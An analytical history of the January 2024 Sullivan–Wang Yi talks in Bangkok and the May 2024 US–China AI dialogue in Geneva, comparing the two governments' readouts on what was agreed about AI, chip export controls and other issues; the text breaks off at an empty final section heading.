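# The Sullivan–Wang Yi talks in Bangkok, January 2024, and the first US–China government dialogue on AI

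## Who met in Bangkok, and what their presidents had asked of them

On 26 and 27 January 2024, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to US President Joe Biden, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, held more than twelve hours of talks in Bangkok. They were following up on the summit between Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. Their agenda included a plan for the two governments' first formal talks on artificial intelligence, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

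It is harder to say how much of this Sullivan and Wang settled in Bangkok, because they issued no joint text and the two governments' separate accounts differ on this point. The answer depends largely on what the presidents had already agreed at Woodside, where the wording on AI was vague.

### The two officials

The US national security adviser works in the White House, coordinates foreign and defence policy across departments and reports directly to the president, but runs no department. The White House chose Sullivan for these talks because a national security adviser can travel more quietly than a secretary of state, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank that interviewed former officials for a history of Biden's China policy.

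The White House announced Wang for Bangkok as a member of the Politburo (the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen people), director of the Office of the Foreign Affairs Commission, and foreign minister. The directorship, a party post, counted for more than the ministry because in China the party ranks above the state. In 2021, Yang Jiechi was director and Wang was foreign minister. Wang gave up the ministry when he succeeded Yang around the start of 2023. He took it back that July, after his own successor, Qin Gang, lost the job for reasons that Beijing did not make public (The Diplomat, 2024).

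Wang attended the Bangkok talks in his role as a party official. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), gives his two party titles but not his post as foreign minister. According to The Diplomat's *US National Security Advisor, China's Top Foreign Policy Official Met in Thailand*, this was a matter of protocol, because his party office ranks above his ministry post and is the counterpart of Sullivan's position.

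Former US officials told the Carnegie Endowment that requests raised at this level could move parts of the Chinese government that the foreign ministry could not, such as the Ministry of Public Security, which handled narcotics enforcement. AI was also led by agencies outside the foreign ministry. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan noted in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023) that the Cyberspace Administration of China had led on AI regulation, while the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the country's delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn. China's leaders had sent mixed messages about which of the two would represent the country abroad. If the narcotics case is any guide, a party official with Xi's trust stood a better chance than a minister of getting these agencies to send a delegation.

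### The strategic channel

US officials call the meetings between the national security adviser and the head of the Chinese Communist Party's foreign affairs office the "strategic channel". It goes back to Henry Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in 1971. Several later administrations kept it up, but it declined during Donald Trump's first term. Biden and Xi agreed to revive it when they met in Bali in November 2022. Three months later a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States and an American fighter shot it down, which stalled the plan until spring.

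Sullivan and Wang first used the channel in Vienna on 10 and 11 May 2023. They met again in Malta that September. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2023) dates that meeting to the 16th and 17th, while the Carnegie Endowment gives the 17th to the 19th. On 27 October Wang came to Washington, where he saw Biden and met separately with Sullivan at Blair House, the government's guest house. He and Sullivan met in Bangkok in January 2024, and Sullivan travelled to Beijing for a fifth and last round that August.

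On a call with reporters on 27 January, a senior White House official counted Bangkok as the fourth meeting with Wang and the eighth in the channel. That leaves four with Yang, which the official did not list. The Financial Times correspondent Sevastopulo (2024), in *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China*, counts Bangkok as the third round with Wang because he leaves out the October visit to Washington, which he treats as preparation for the summit. There is some support for this, since the official said that every meeting in the channel had been held over two days, and the Carnegie Endowment lists only one day for Washington.

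The meetings were long, private and rather dull. "You fly in, you drive to the hotel, you go into the room," one US official told Sevastopulo, adding that you then sit there for hours. Aides on both sides negotiated beforehand over the agenda, the secrecy and the public statements that would follow. A typical round had one session on bilateral matters, another on the rest of the world and a third on Taiwan, which only Sullivan and one or two others attended for the American side. These arrangements were a reaction to the March 2021 meeting in Anchorage, where Sullivan and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had met Yang and Wang and the two delegations had quarrelled in front of the cameras.

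The channel's American organisers did not want joint statements. Sarah Beran, the White House official responsible for China, told the Carnegie Endowment that there would be "no long list of deliverables" and that such lists were the wrong measure of success. The lack of an agreed text from Bangkok is therefore no sign that the talks went badly.

Sullivan and Wang also used the channel to prepare what their presidents would later announce. They had already discussed creating an AI dialogue in Malta, two months before Woodside, according to Sevastopulo, who interviewed officials from both governments. So when Biden and Xi told their teams to follow up on AI, the idea was in good part one that Sullivan and Wang had worked on first.

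### What a readout can prove

Most of what the public knows about these meetings comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a diplomatic meeting. A readout is usually a page or less, and officials don't need the other side's consent to write it. Each government prefers to write its own because the two would have to agree on every sentence of a joint text. Separate readouts also let each government report its own leader's complaints in full and leave out the other side's reply.

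A readout is good evidence of what a government was willing to say in public on a given day. When two governments separately report the same commitment, it is hard to doubt that they made it. But if "the two sides agreed" appears in only one readout, it is still one side's claim.

A topic's absence from an official account is weak evidence that it was not discussed. In the Chinese account of Woodside, Biden repeats five assurances to Xi, including that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". The American account omits them, so someone who read only that account could not tell whether he gave them. The US readout of the Bangkok talks also omits Sullivan's complaints about Chinese trade practices, which reporters learned of only because the senior official mentioned them on the call.

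When passages in two governments' readouts match almost word for word, the two teams have usually negotiated the language in advance. The Woodside readouts share a long sentence about preventing conflict, keeping lines of communication open and coexisting peacefully. They also name the same sets of military talks, but their passages on AI do not match.

### What Biden and Xi agreed on AI

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed that they needed to deal with the risks of "advanced AI systems" and to make AI safer by means of "U.S.-China government talks". "Advanced AI" was the American term for the most capable systems.

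Chinese texts call the summit the San Francisco meeting. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the presidents "agreed to promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI". Later the same day the ministry published Wang's own list of results, *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), which states more briefly and firmly that the presidents "agreed to establish government talks on artificial intelligence". Wang listed the talks under global governance, next to climate change.

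Read strictly, the White House recorded a shared concern and named talks as the way to address it, while the Chinese ministry recorded an agreement to hold talks. Neither promised a "mechanism", meaning a standing body that would hold a series of meetings. China's account of Bangkok introduced that word for the AI talks. The closest wording in November was "establishing an intergovernmental dialogue", in the party-run Global Times' *China-US San Francisco summit concludes, agreeing on enhancing cooperation on AI* (2023).

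The strict reading is probably too hard on the Americans, because Biden plainly thought he had agreed to a meeting. He told reporters after the summit that "we're going to get our experts together" on the risks and safety of AI, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), and listed this as the third result of the day, after narcotics and military contacts. Neither president had agreed to anything more definite. Both governments announced a working group on narcotics, but neither text gives a date, level of seniority or lead agency for the AI talks. The White House readout also ends with a list of ten fields for continuing consultation between officials, which includes agriculture and disability issues but not AI.

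The two sides also described the subject differently. The Americans wrote about risk and safety, neither of which the Chinese text mentions in connection with AI. Xi listed AI with climate change among the "emerging areas" where the two countries had common interests, and the ministry reported that Biden was ready to strengthen cooperation on AI. Sheehan, who wrote the AI part of the commentary by Huang and colleagues, called the Chinese statement the vaguer of the two. It was vaguer about the subject, but Wang's list is the plainest of the official texts on whether talks would take place at all. The difference affected the agenda because China had a large complaint about trade ready to raise. Talks on AI in general could easily include that complaint, but talks limited to the safety of advanced systems would leave little room for it.

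### The export controls

The complaint concerned computer chips. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Companies use such chips to train AI models, and Biden's advisers believed that AI systems would keep getting more powerful as the computing power behind them grew, so an early restriction would have large effects later. On 17 October 2023, four weeks before Woodside, the department tightened the rules. It now judged a chip by its total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres, which brought many weaker data-centre chips and some high-performing gaming chips under control as well. In a series of speeches,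 Sullivan had described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Chinese leaders did not believe the controls were so limited. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Biden at Woodside that the controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", that they were an attempt to contain China's development, and that the United States should lift its unilateral sanctions. According to the White House, Biden answered that he would continue to prevent advanced American technology from being used against American security. His government was thus asking China to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems while trying to deny it the chips to build them, and Sullivan spoke for both policies.

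### January 2024

On 13 January, Taiwan had elected as president Lai Ching-te, whom Chinese officials had called a dangerous separatist. Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships in the Red Sea, and Washington wanted Beijing to help stop the attacks by pressing Iran, Hong Kong Free Press reported. But the US and Chinese militaries were talking again, after China had broken off contacts over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had held a video meeting with his Chinese counterpart on 21 December, and defence officials had resumed their regular policy talks in early January.

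## What each government said was settled in Bangkok

Both governments published readouts of the talks on Saturday 27 January 2024, and a senior White House official briefed reporters by telephone the same day. The American readout is a single paragraph, while the Chinese one is longer and much of it covers Wang's complaints.

| Subject | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
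| AI | "Discussed next steps towards holding" a dialogue in the spring | Agreed to hold the "first meeting" of a dialogue mechanism this spring |
| Counternarcotics | Welcomed the launch of a working group on 30 January | Agreed to launch the group "in the near future" |
| Military contacts | Recognised recent progress and the importance of keeping the channels open | Agreed to make good use of existing channels, military ones included |
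| The presidents | Committed to more high-level diplomacy, including a Biden–Xi call | Agreed that the presidents would "maintain regular contact"; no mention of a call |
| Taiwan | Sullivan stressed peace and stability across the Taiwan Strait | Wang called "Taiwan independence" the biggest risk and asked Washington to support "peaceful reunification" |
| Economic security | Nothing | Wang objected to "overstretching" security; the two sides agreed to keep discussing where its boundary lies |

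The Chinese account was firmer than the American one on AI, but not on every subject. The ministry was vague about the narcotics group, which was due to open three days later, and it left out the presidents' telephone call, which Sullivan soon afterwards said he and Wang had agreed on.

The Diplomat pointed out that Taiwan is the first dispute in the Chinese readout and comes near the end of the American one. Taiwan's election two weeks earlier did not prompt the talks, which the two sides had been planning since the end of 2023, according to Wu (2024) in *Wang-Sullivan meeting creates momentum for future progress in China-US ties*, a Global Times article. The two governments were somewhat closer on Taiwan than their readouts suggest. Wang wanted Washington to act on its commitment not to support Taiwan's independence. The American readout omits that commitment, but the official on the call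 repeated it, along with American opposition to unilateral changes by either side. Diao Daming of Renmin University, whom Global Times interviewed alongside Wu, saw a "directional consensus" in this.

### "Discussed" and "agreed"

The White House wrote that Sullivan and Wang "discussed next steps towards holding" an AI dialogue in the spring. The Chinese ministry wrote that the two sides had "agreed" to hold "the first meeting" of an "inter-governmental dialogue mechanism on artificial intelligence" that spring, as part of a long list of steps to carry out what it called the "San Francisco vision".

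The contested words are unlikely to be one translator's slip. China's state news agency, Xinhua, issued its own English reports, whose wording differs slightly from the ministry's. The ministry called the talks "productive", for instance, while Xinhua called them "fruitful" in China Daily's *Top Chinese diplomat meets US national security advisor* (2024). But the contested words all appear in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to boost cooperation ...* (2024), which reports that the two countries "have agreed" to the first meeting of an AI dialogue "mechanism". It is therefore fairly certain that Beijing meant to use these words, though Xinhua's report doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true, since Xinhua is an arm of the same state.

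The American official gave reporters slightly more detail than the readout. The official said both sides had repeated their interest in discussing challenges such as the "safety and risks posed by advanced forms of AI". According to the White House transcript, the United States expected to hold the dialogue in the spring but did not yet have a date. If the time stamp on its website is in Beijing time, the Chinese ministry had posted its version about an hour before the call began, so a reporter could have asked whether the two sides had agreed to a meeting or only discussed one. Five reporters asked the official about Iran, fentanyl, North Korea, the South China Sea and other matters, but none asked about AI.

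Sullivan went further three days later. On 30 January he spoke in Washington at an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, and the University of California, San Diego. Stephen Hadley, who had been George W. Bush's national security adviser, asked him whether Bangkok had produced any breakthroughs. Sullivan began with AI. According to the Council's transcript, *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, he said the main results were to "kind of fix the launch of this AI dialogue", which would "get going this spring", and that he and Wang had "talked through what the elements of that would look like". He was speaking off the cuff to a friendly audience about his own trip, and "kind of" weakens the claim. But he had been in the room, and "fix the launch" suggests that China had agreed to the dialogue rather than merely discussed it.

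Accounts of the same event differ on how long the talks lasted. Magnier wrote in the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues* that Sullivan had described nine hours of talks with Wang. That figure is not in the transcript, and the Council's president, Michael Froman, introduced Sullivan as fresh from "twelve hours of back-to-back negotiations". The official on the call had also said over twelve hours, and the White House spokesman John Kirby said "more than 12 hours" on the record the following Monday, according to The Week's *US and Chinese officials hold over 12-hour meet in Bangkok WH* (2024). Twelve is the better figure, although most people who give it probably got it from the White House.

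### Do the two governments just write differently?

Much of the gap between the readouts may reflect drafting habits rather than a real disagreement, since American officials tend to write "discussed" where Chinese officials write "agreed". The White House did not use the word "agreed" anywhere in its Bangkok readout, even about the narcotics group, whose launch date it gave in the next sentence. The Chinese ministry used a single "agreed" for a whole list of items, including both the AI meeting and a promise to "take further steps" on cultural exchange, so the word is weak evidence of how firm any one item was.

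The two governments' accounts differed again when Sullivan and Wang next met, near Beijing in August 2024. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two sides had agreed on a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House wrote that they had "discussed progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk.

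Habit only partly explains the White House's wording. After the first Sullivan–Wang round, in Vienna in May 2023, it wrote that the two sides "agreed to maintain" the strategic channel, so its drafters were willing to use the word. In the Bangkok readout they "welcomed" the narcotics launch and "committed" to keeping the channel open, both of which are stronger than discussing next steps. The August texts follow the same pattern. The Chinese sentence about a second AI round also covered a call between the two militaries' theatre commanders. The White House confirmed plans for the call but did not mention a second AI round. Its officials seem to have decided item by item what to endorse, and they were right to be careful about the AI talks. Xiao (2026) noted in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the two governments held no official AI talks in the two years after Geneva.

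The weak verb in January was probably deliberate. The lack of a date is enough to explain it, but domestic politics may also have played a part. 2024 was an election year, and the official on the call took care to say that talking to Beijing did "not indicate a change in approach". The Diplomat interpreted this as an attempt to fend off the charge that Biden was soft on China.

In his prepared speech on 30 January, Sullivan said that the presidents had announced the AI dialogue at Woodside and that he had gone to Bangkok to advance it. Bangkok visibly added only the timing, and the White House readout supports only a shared expectation that the two governments would meet in the spring. The common statement that Sullivan and Wang "agreed to convene" the dialogue in Bangkok is defensible, but the American evidence for it is Sullivan's answer to Hadley, not the readout, and it gives Bangkok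 too much of the credit.

### A first meeting of what?

The Chinese claim that the two sides had agreed on a "mechanism", which implies more than one meeting, is much harder to support. The White House's phrase "dialogue on AI" could describe a single meeting. Sullivan came closest to the Chinese position when he spoke of a "launch" and of the dialogue getting going, which suggests more than one meeting. But he did not say how often the two sides would meet or for how long.

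He was generally unenthusiastic about such arrangements. In the same speech he ruled out recreating "the now-outdated structures and mechanisms from an earlier period", and said the administration was not interested in "dialogue just for dialogue's sake". It wanted a small number of working-level consultations in "discrete, carefully chosen areas", such as counternarcotics. American officials called the narcotics group "a critical mechanism" in the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024), but they did not use the word "mechanism" for the AI talks in the January readout or on the call.

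It is also unclear how much Beijing meant by "mechanism". The sentence in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs readout that applied the word to AI also used "mechanisms" for the whole range of existing contacts with Washington, from finance to climate change. The day after the Bangkok talks, the Global Times, citing media reports, reported that the two countries would hold a dialogue "on AI risks", which is closer to the American description than to the ministry's. By August, the ministry's English text referred to the AI dialogue as "governmental talks" instead, although it still mentioned a second round.

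Beijing had a reason to want a standing mechanism. Wang had opened by asking the Americans to treat China as an equal and not "in a condescending way", and a permanent forum in which the two governments dealt with AI as peers would have served that purpose well. The mechanism is best regarded as China's aim, which the United States neither accepted nor contradicted in public.

### What they left open

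Neither readout gives a location, lead agencies, the rank of the attendees or an agenda for the AI dialogue. At Woodside the White House had written about the risks of advanced AI systems, but its Bangkok readout, like the Chinese one, mentions only "AI". Only the official on the call was more specific, giving safety and risk as examples of what the two sides might discuss.

Sullivan explained on 30 January why he wanted the talks to be narrow. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked him whether Washington would back a strong European treaty on AI and human rights. Sullivan replied that the United States had a "very different vision" of AI governance from China's, so the dialogue would concentrate on the responsibility of two major AI powers to manage the risks. On this view, the talks were possible because they would leave out most of what governments argue about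 when they regulate AI, such as surveillance and free expression.

Military uses of AI are the largest gap in these accounts. Rotenberg mentioned the risk of AI in warfare while asking about the treaty, but Sullivan did not respond to that point. Neither readout connects AI with weapons or with the military contacts that both describe elsewhere, but neither excludes military uses from the dialogue. Sullivan and Wang may have discussed them when they went over the "elements" of the dialogue, but Sullivan did not tell his audience what those elements were.

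The narcotics working group shows how little was settled in Bangkok. Watson (2024) announced on 28 January, in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Counternarcotics Working Group*, that Jen Daskal, the deputy homeland security adviser, would lead a delegation from several agencies to Beijing on 30 and 31 January. The group was meant to coordinate action against the production, financing and distribution of illicit drugs, and it opened on schedule. According to the official on the call, China had already sent its chemical industry a notice about criminal liability for trafficking in fentanyl ingredients and had moved to shut down a number of companies.

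The military contacts were only partly settled. The official could name the next ones, which were talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (a forum on safety at sea and in the air), calls between theatre commanders and calls between defence ministers. But the official could say only that they would take place in the spring or "in the coming months".

The White House gave only a season for the AI talks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two governments were restarting cooperation on narcotics and military contacts, whereas they had never held formal talks on AI. But it does show that the White House was willing to publish the details of a meeting once the two governments had settled them.

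### The argument about technology

Sullivan and Wang also disagreed about how far a government may restrict trade in the name of security. This mattered for AI because of the American controls on advanced chips. Wang accepted that every country has security concerns but said that they must be "legitimate and reasonable". He said governments should not engage in "politicizing or overstretching" security or use it to "suppress and contain other countries' development".

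The readout omits the American reply, which the official gave reporters on the call. Sullivan had repeated to Wang what Biden told Xi at Woodside about protecting advanced American technology. The official described the policy as "de-risking, not decoupling", meaning that Washington wanted to reduce particular dangers without separating the two economies. The official said it was still a "small yard, high fence", limited to a "narrow band" of the most advanced technologies with military significance.

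Both men therefore accepted that security can justify some restrictions, but they differed over who decides where the restrictions stop. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Sullivan confirmed that he and Wang had discussed the boundary between economics and national security, and said that they did not have "completely converging perspectives". He said the conversation could not be a "one-way street", because China had also for many years taken measures on security grounds that hurt American companies and workers.

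Hadley pressed Sullivan on the weak point in the American case, asking whether Washington should admit that some of its security measures were damaging the Chinese economy, whatever their purpose. Sullivan answered that his government had told Beijing in advance what it planned and why, but he did not address the damage. He then said that the world should expect more updates to the chip controls, because officials would have to apply the same standards to new technology as it appeared. That policy is coherent, but it sets no fixed limit on which technologies may be restricted, and Beijing could easily see it as a plan to keep China permanently behind.

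The Chinese ministry wrote that the two sides had agreed to discuss the boundary further. The American official said that both sides welcomed continued communication in "economic channels", including those run by Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. This suited Washington, which could then keep the AI dialogue for safety. But nothing in either readout required China to limit its complaint about chips to the economic channels.

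## The Geneva meeting of May 2024 as a test of the Bangkok commitment

After Bangkok, the AI talks were planned for spring but had no date. The two governments formally announced the date on 13 May, and their delegations met in Geneva the next day, within the promised season and 108 days after Sullivan and Wang had finished. A meeting in May is consistent with both January readouts, so it does not show which was more accurate. The preparations for Geneva are slightly better evidence on that question.

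### From Bangkok to Geneva

Biden and Xi spoke by telephone on 2 April 2024, before the Geneva meeting, in their first call since July 2022. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on the Bilateral Relationship* (2024), Sullivan and Wang had discussed in Bangkok holding a call in the first quarter of the year, which ended two days before the presidents spoke. On the evening of 1 April, a White House official told reporters that the two governments were "working towards" an AI dialogue "in the coming weeks". She also mentioned a United Nations resolution on AI of 21 March, which both countries had co-sponsored with more than 100 others.

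The two governments' accounts of the call added little. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024) lists "talks to address AI-related risks" among the Woodside items on which the presidents reviewed progress. According to the Chinese readout, which the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024) published in Chinese and English, the presidents "tasked their teams" with "dialogue and cooperation" on AI, narcotics and climate.

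Secretary of State Blinken went to Beijing later that month and met Wang on 26 April. "We agreed to hold the first U.S.-PRC talks on artificial intelligence," he told reporters, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'*. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024), the two sides announced "the first meeting" of the intergovernmental dialogue. For the first time since Bangkok, both governments publicly reported the same commitment to meet.

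Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, dates the agreement to Blinken's visit. If it is right, the White House had good reason to write only "discussed" in January. But diplomats often announce the same agreement more than once, and Keaten's (2024) Associated Press report, *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*, traces this one back to the Woodside summit. Han's (2024) preview of the meeting in the South China Morning Post, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, adds that the two sides had held several conversations about the agenda since the summit. The agreement seems to have become firmer over six months rather than come from a single meeting.

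On 13 May each government announced the Geneva meeting and described it as a result of the presidents' summit. Neither mentioned Bangkok.

### What each side wanted from the meeting

American officials had briefed reporters the previous Friday, 10 May. They said the talks were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They expected no "deliverables" and, Han reported, no joint statement. Each side would explain how it regulated AI at home and what it meant by "risk" and "safety". The Americans also planned to describe their requirements for safety tests and the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading AI companies, Keaten wrote.

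The officials ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research, and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies included the export controls on chips. The officials also planned to complain about China's use of AI, which they said often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

US officials were vaguer about nuclear weapons. The United States had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, and the State Department was pressing China and Russia to make the same pledge. In February, Sheehan had suggested such a commitment as an opening gesture, calling it "not a huge sacrifice" in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024). But when a reporter asked whether the issue would be a priority for the Americans in Geneva, an official replied that they expected to discuss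 "the full range of risks" and would not prejudge any specifics.

Officials gave two reasons for holding a meeting with such modest aims. One said that intense competition required diplomacy "to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict", as quoted in NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024). Simply holding the meeting could also serve a more tactical purpose that another official described to Han and other reporters: Washington would have more credibility in promoting its approach to AI around the world "if we're seen as engaging seriously with the PRC".

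China announced a broader agenda than the United States did. The two sides would discuss AI's technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to the foreign ministry's announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The White House announcement mentions only the risks of advanced AI systems and how the two governments sought to address them. Xinhua also reported that both sides had agreed to the longer list, which is plausible because American officials had also spoken of communicating "respective areas of concern". That wording was broad enough to include American complaints about Chinese AI and Chinese complaints about US export controls on chips, which Washington could refuse to negotiate over but could not stop China from raising.

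Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China hoped to gain insight and influence from such discussions and to show itself as a responsible power. He did not expect much on military uses. He said that Chinese policy experts supported keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but that the subject was "politically unappealing" to China's leaders.

### The delegations

Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side. His delegation also included officials from:

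- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration of China
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the party body that Wang directed.

The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry list the same participants, so there is little doubt about who took part. Previews had named only the foreign ministry and the planning agency on the Chinese side, but the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration also attended, under the foreign ministry's leadership. Both had been candidates to represent China abroad on AI. We would expect them to attend if Wang's party office could bring in agencies that his ministry could not, although Xi's own commitment at Woodside might have been enough.

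Reports differed on how senior the officials were. Han's article called the talks "high-level", but Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) described the American leaders as "mid-level officials". The second description is more accurate, because neither they nor Yang held ministerial rank. Neither side listed its defence ministry among the participants. The Commerce Department's presence does not show that the Americans were prepared to discuss the chip controls, because the department also housed the standards institute that had written the government's AI risk framework.

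Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry had sent Yang, from its department for North America, instead of someone from its arms control department, which handled negotiations on global AI governance. It concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, while the Americans had sent technology officials for a professional exchange on safety. Former participants later argued about this mismatch. The newsletter's conclusion is reasonable, but the list of delegates alone doesn't prove it, because the four technical agencies with Yang could have supplied the expertise that his department lacked.

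### Two accounts of one meeting

The two governments published separate accounts on 15 May, the day after the meeting. Both called the discussion "constructive". The White House also called it "candid", a word diplomats often use for disagreement, and China called it "in-depth" and "professional".

According to the White House, the delegations exchanged views on "AI safety and risk management". The Americans said that AI systems must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" for developing and developed countries to benefit from them, and that governments should keep building a global consensus on that basis. They also "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC".

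The Chinese account also covers risk but gives more space to global governance. China wanted the United Nations to be "the main channel" for governing AI and offered to help form a global framework and standards, according to the official English version in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). China also "made clear its solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI.

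Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. There is little reason to doubt that both were raised, since American officials had announced theirs in advance and Xi had made China's at Woodside. It is less clear what the Americans meant by "misuse". The White House spokeswoman did not elaborate, according to the Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). Geopolitechs guessed that the word referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Military uses are at least as likely, because the officials who briefed reporters on 10 May had complained specifically about China's military and national security sectors.

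The disagreement over the United Nations was partly about who would write the rules. Keaten and Chan wrote that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States, and that American officials had put most of their effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. In its account, the US government supported a "global consensus" but did not name a forum for it. Both governments had sponsored the UN resolution in March, so Washington did not object to working through the UN, but it had not accepted the UN as the main channel.

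The Chinese delegates may also have tried to reverse the tightening of American technology limits and suggested joint research and development projects. Neither account mentions this, but *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports it without giving a source. The claim does fit a note, quoted by Han before the meeting, in which the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a Washington think tank, said that Beijing would prefer to talk about developing AI cooperatively. If the Chinese did propose joint research, they were asking for something the Americans had publicly refused four days earlier.

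The delegations issued no joint statement, announced no agreed measure, not even on nuclear weapons, and set no date for a second round. The Chinese account calls Geneva the "first meeting" of the dialogue, in line with Beijing's wording since January, and the Americans affirmed the need for "open lines of communication". Geopolitechs concluded that a second round was likely. ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2024) reported a consensus that the AI conversation would be a "continued commitment". That overstates the Chinese text, in which the two sides reaffirm their "continued commitment" to carrying out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. The American text does not report even this as a joint position. The Geneva meeting therefore did not show that the two governments had created a standing mechanism.

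### Was the exchange worth having?

The newsletter Geopolitechs gave the meeting qualified praise as a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", almost exactly what Sullivan had said in January that his government did not want. It described a calm discussion of AI governance as a success in itself, because relations were tense and the two countries had the world's leading AI companies. Sourabh Gupta of ICAS told China Daily that opening a channel was "ground enough" to call the meeting constructive.

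Manoj Harjani made a more careful case in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He accepted that both countries had "set the bar low" but thought they had created a precedent for later talks, which could reduce the risks of miscommunication and cover human control of nuclear weapons. His argument depends on those later talks taking place, and he saw two threats to them: the export controls and the possibility that a Trump administration would suspend the dialogue. Sun and Zhang, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also had the American election in mind when they called for regular mechanisms in *Keeping the genie bottled* (2024). Sun and another colleague called Geneva "a crucial step" but wrote that much more collaboration was needed, including outside government (Xu and Sun, 2024, *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue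 Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*).

The sceptics paid more attention to Washington's actions outside the talks. The ICAS dispatch called the cordiality of the Geneva meeting "deceiving". The Commerce Department was drafting a rule to restrict sales of powerful closed-source AI models to China, and had just revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm supply chips for Huawei's laptops and handsets. A House committee had advanced a bill to widen the president's power to restrict exports of AI systems. The dispatch also claimed that the State Department had kept China out of the AI summit in Seoul a week later, but this is doubtful, since China-US Focus counts China among the participants.

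In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences likewise took the new restrictions as a sign that American hardliners would not change their attitude. These critics were right that Geneva did nothing to slow the controls. But the Americans had said beforehand that it would not, so their point is a better argument against expecting the talks to improve relations than against discussing safety.

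In January, before the Bangkok talks, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass had proposed a more demanding standard in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They thought the dialogue could make lasting progress if it concentrated on "several concrete, tractable issues", but might otherwise become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances". Geneva was a poor start by that standard, because both governments aired grievances and neither reported progress on a concrete issue. But that standard is harsh for a one-day meeting between officials who had never held formal talks on the subject.

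The Geneva meeting easily satisfied the White House's own standard, an exchange of views. But such an exchange reduces risk only if someone later acts differently because of it, and by June 2024 neither government had reported changing a safety test, a military practice or a rule because of what it heard in Geneva. Officials may have learned something useful in private, but the public record from that spring shows only that the two governments met when they had said they would.

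## What participants and later events show about the dialogue's results

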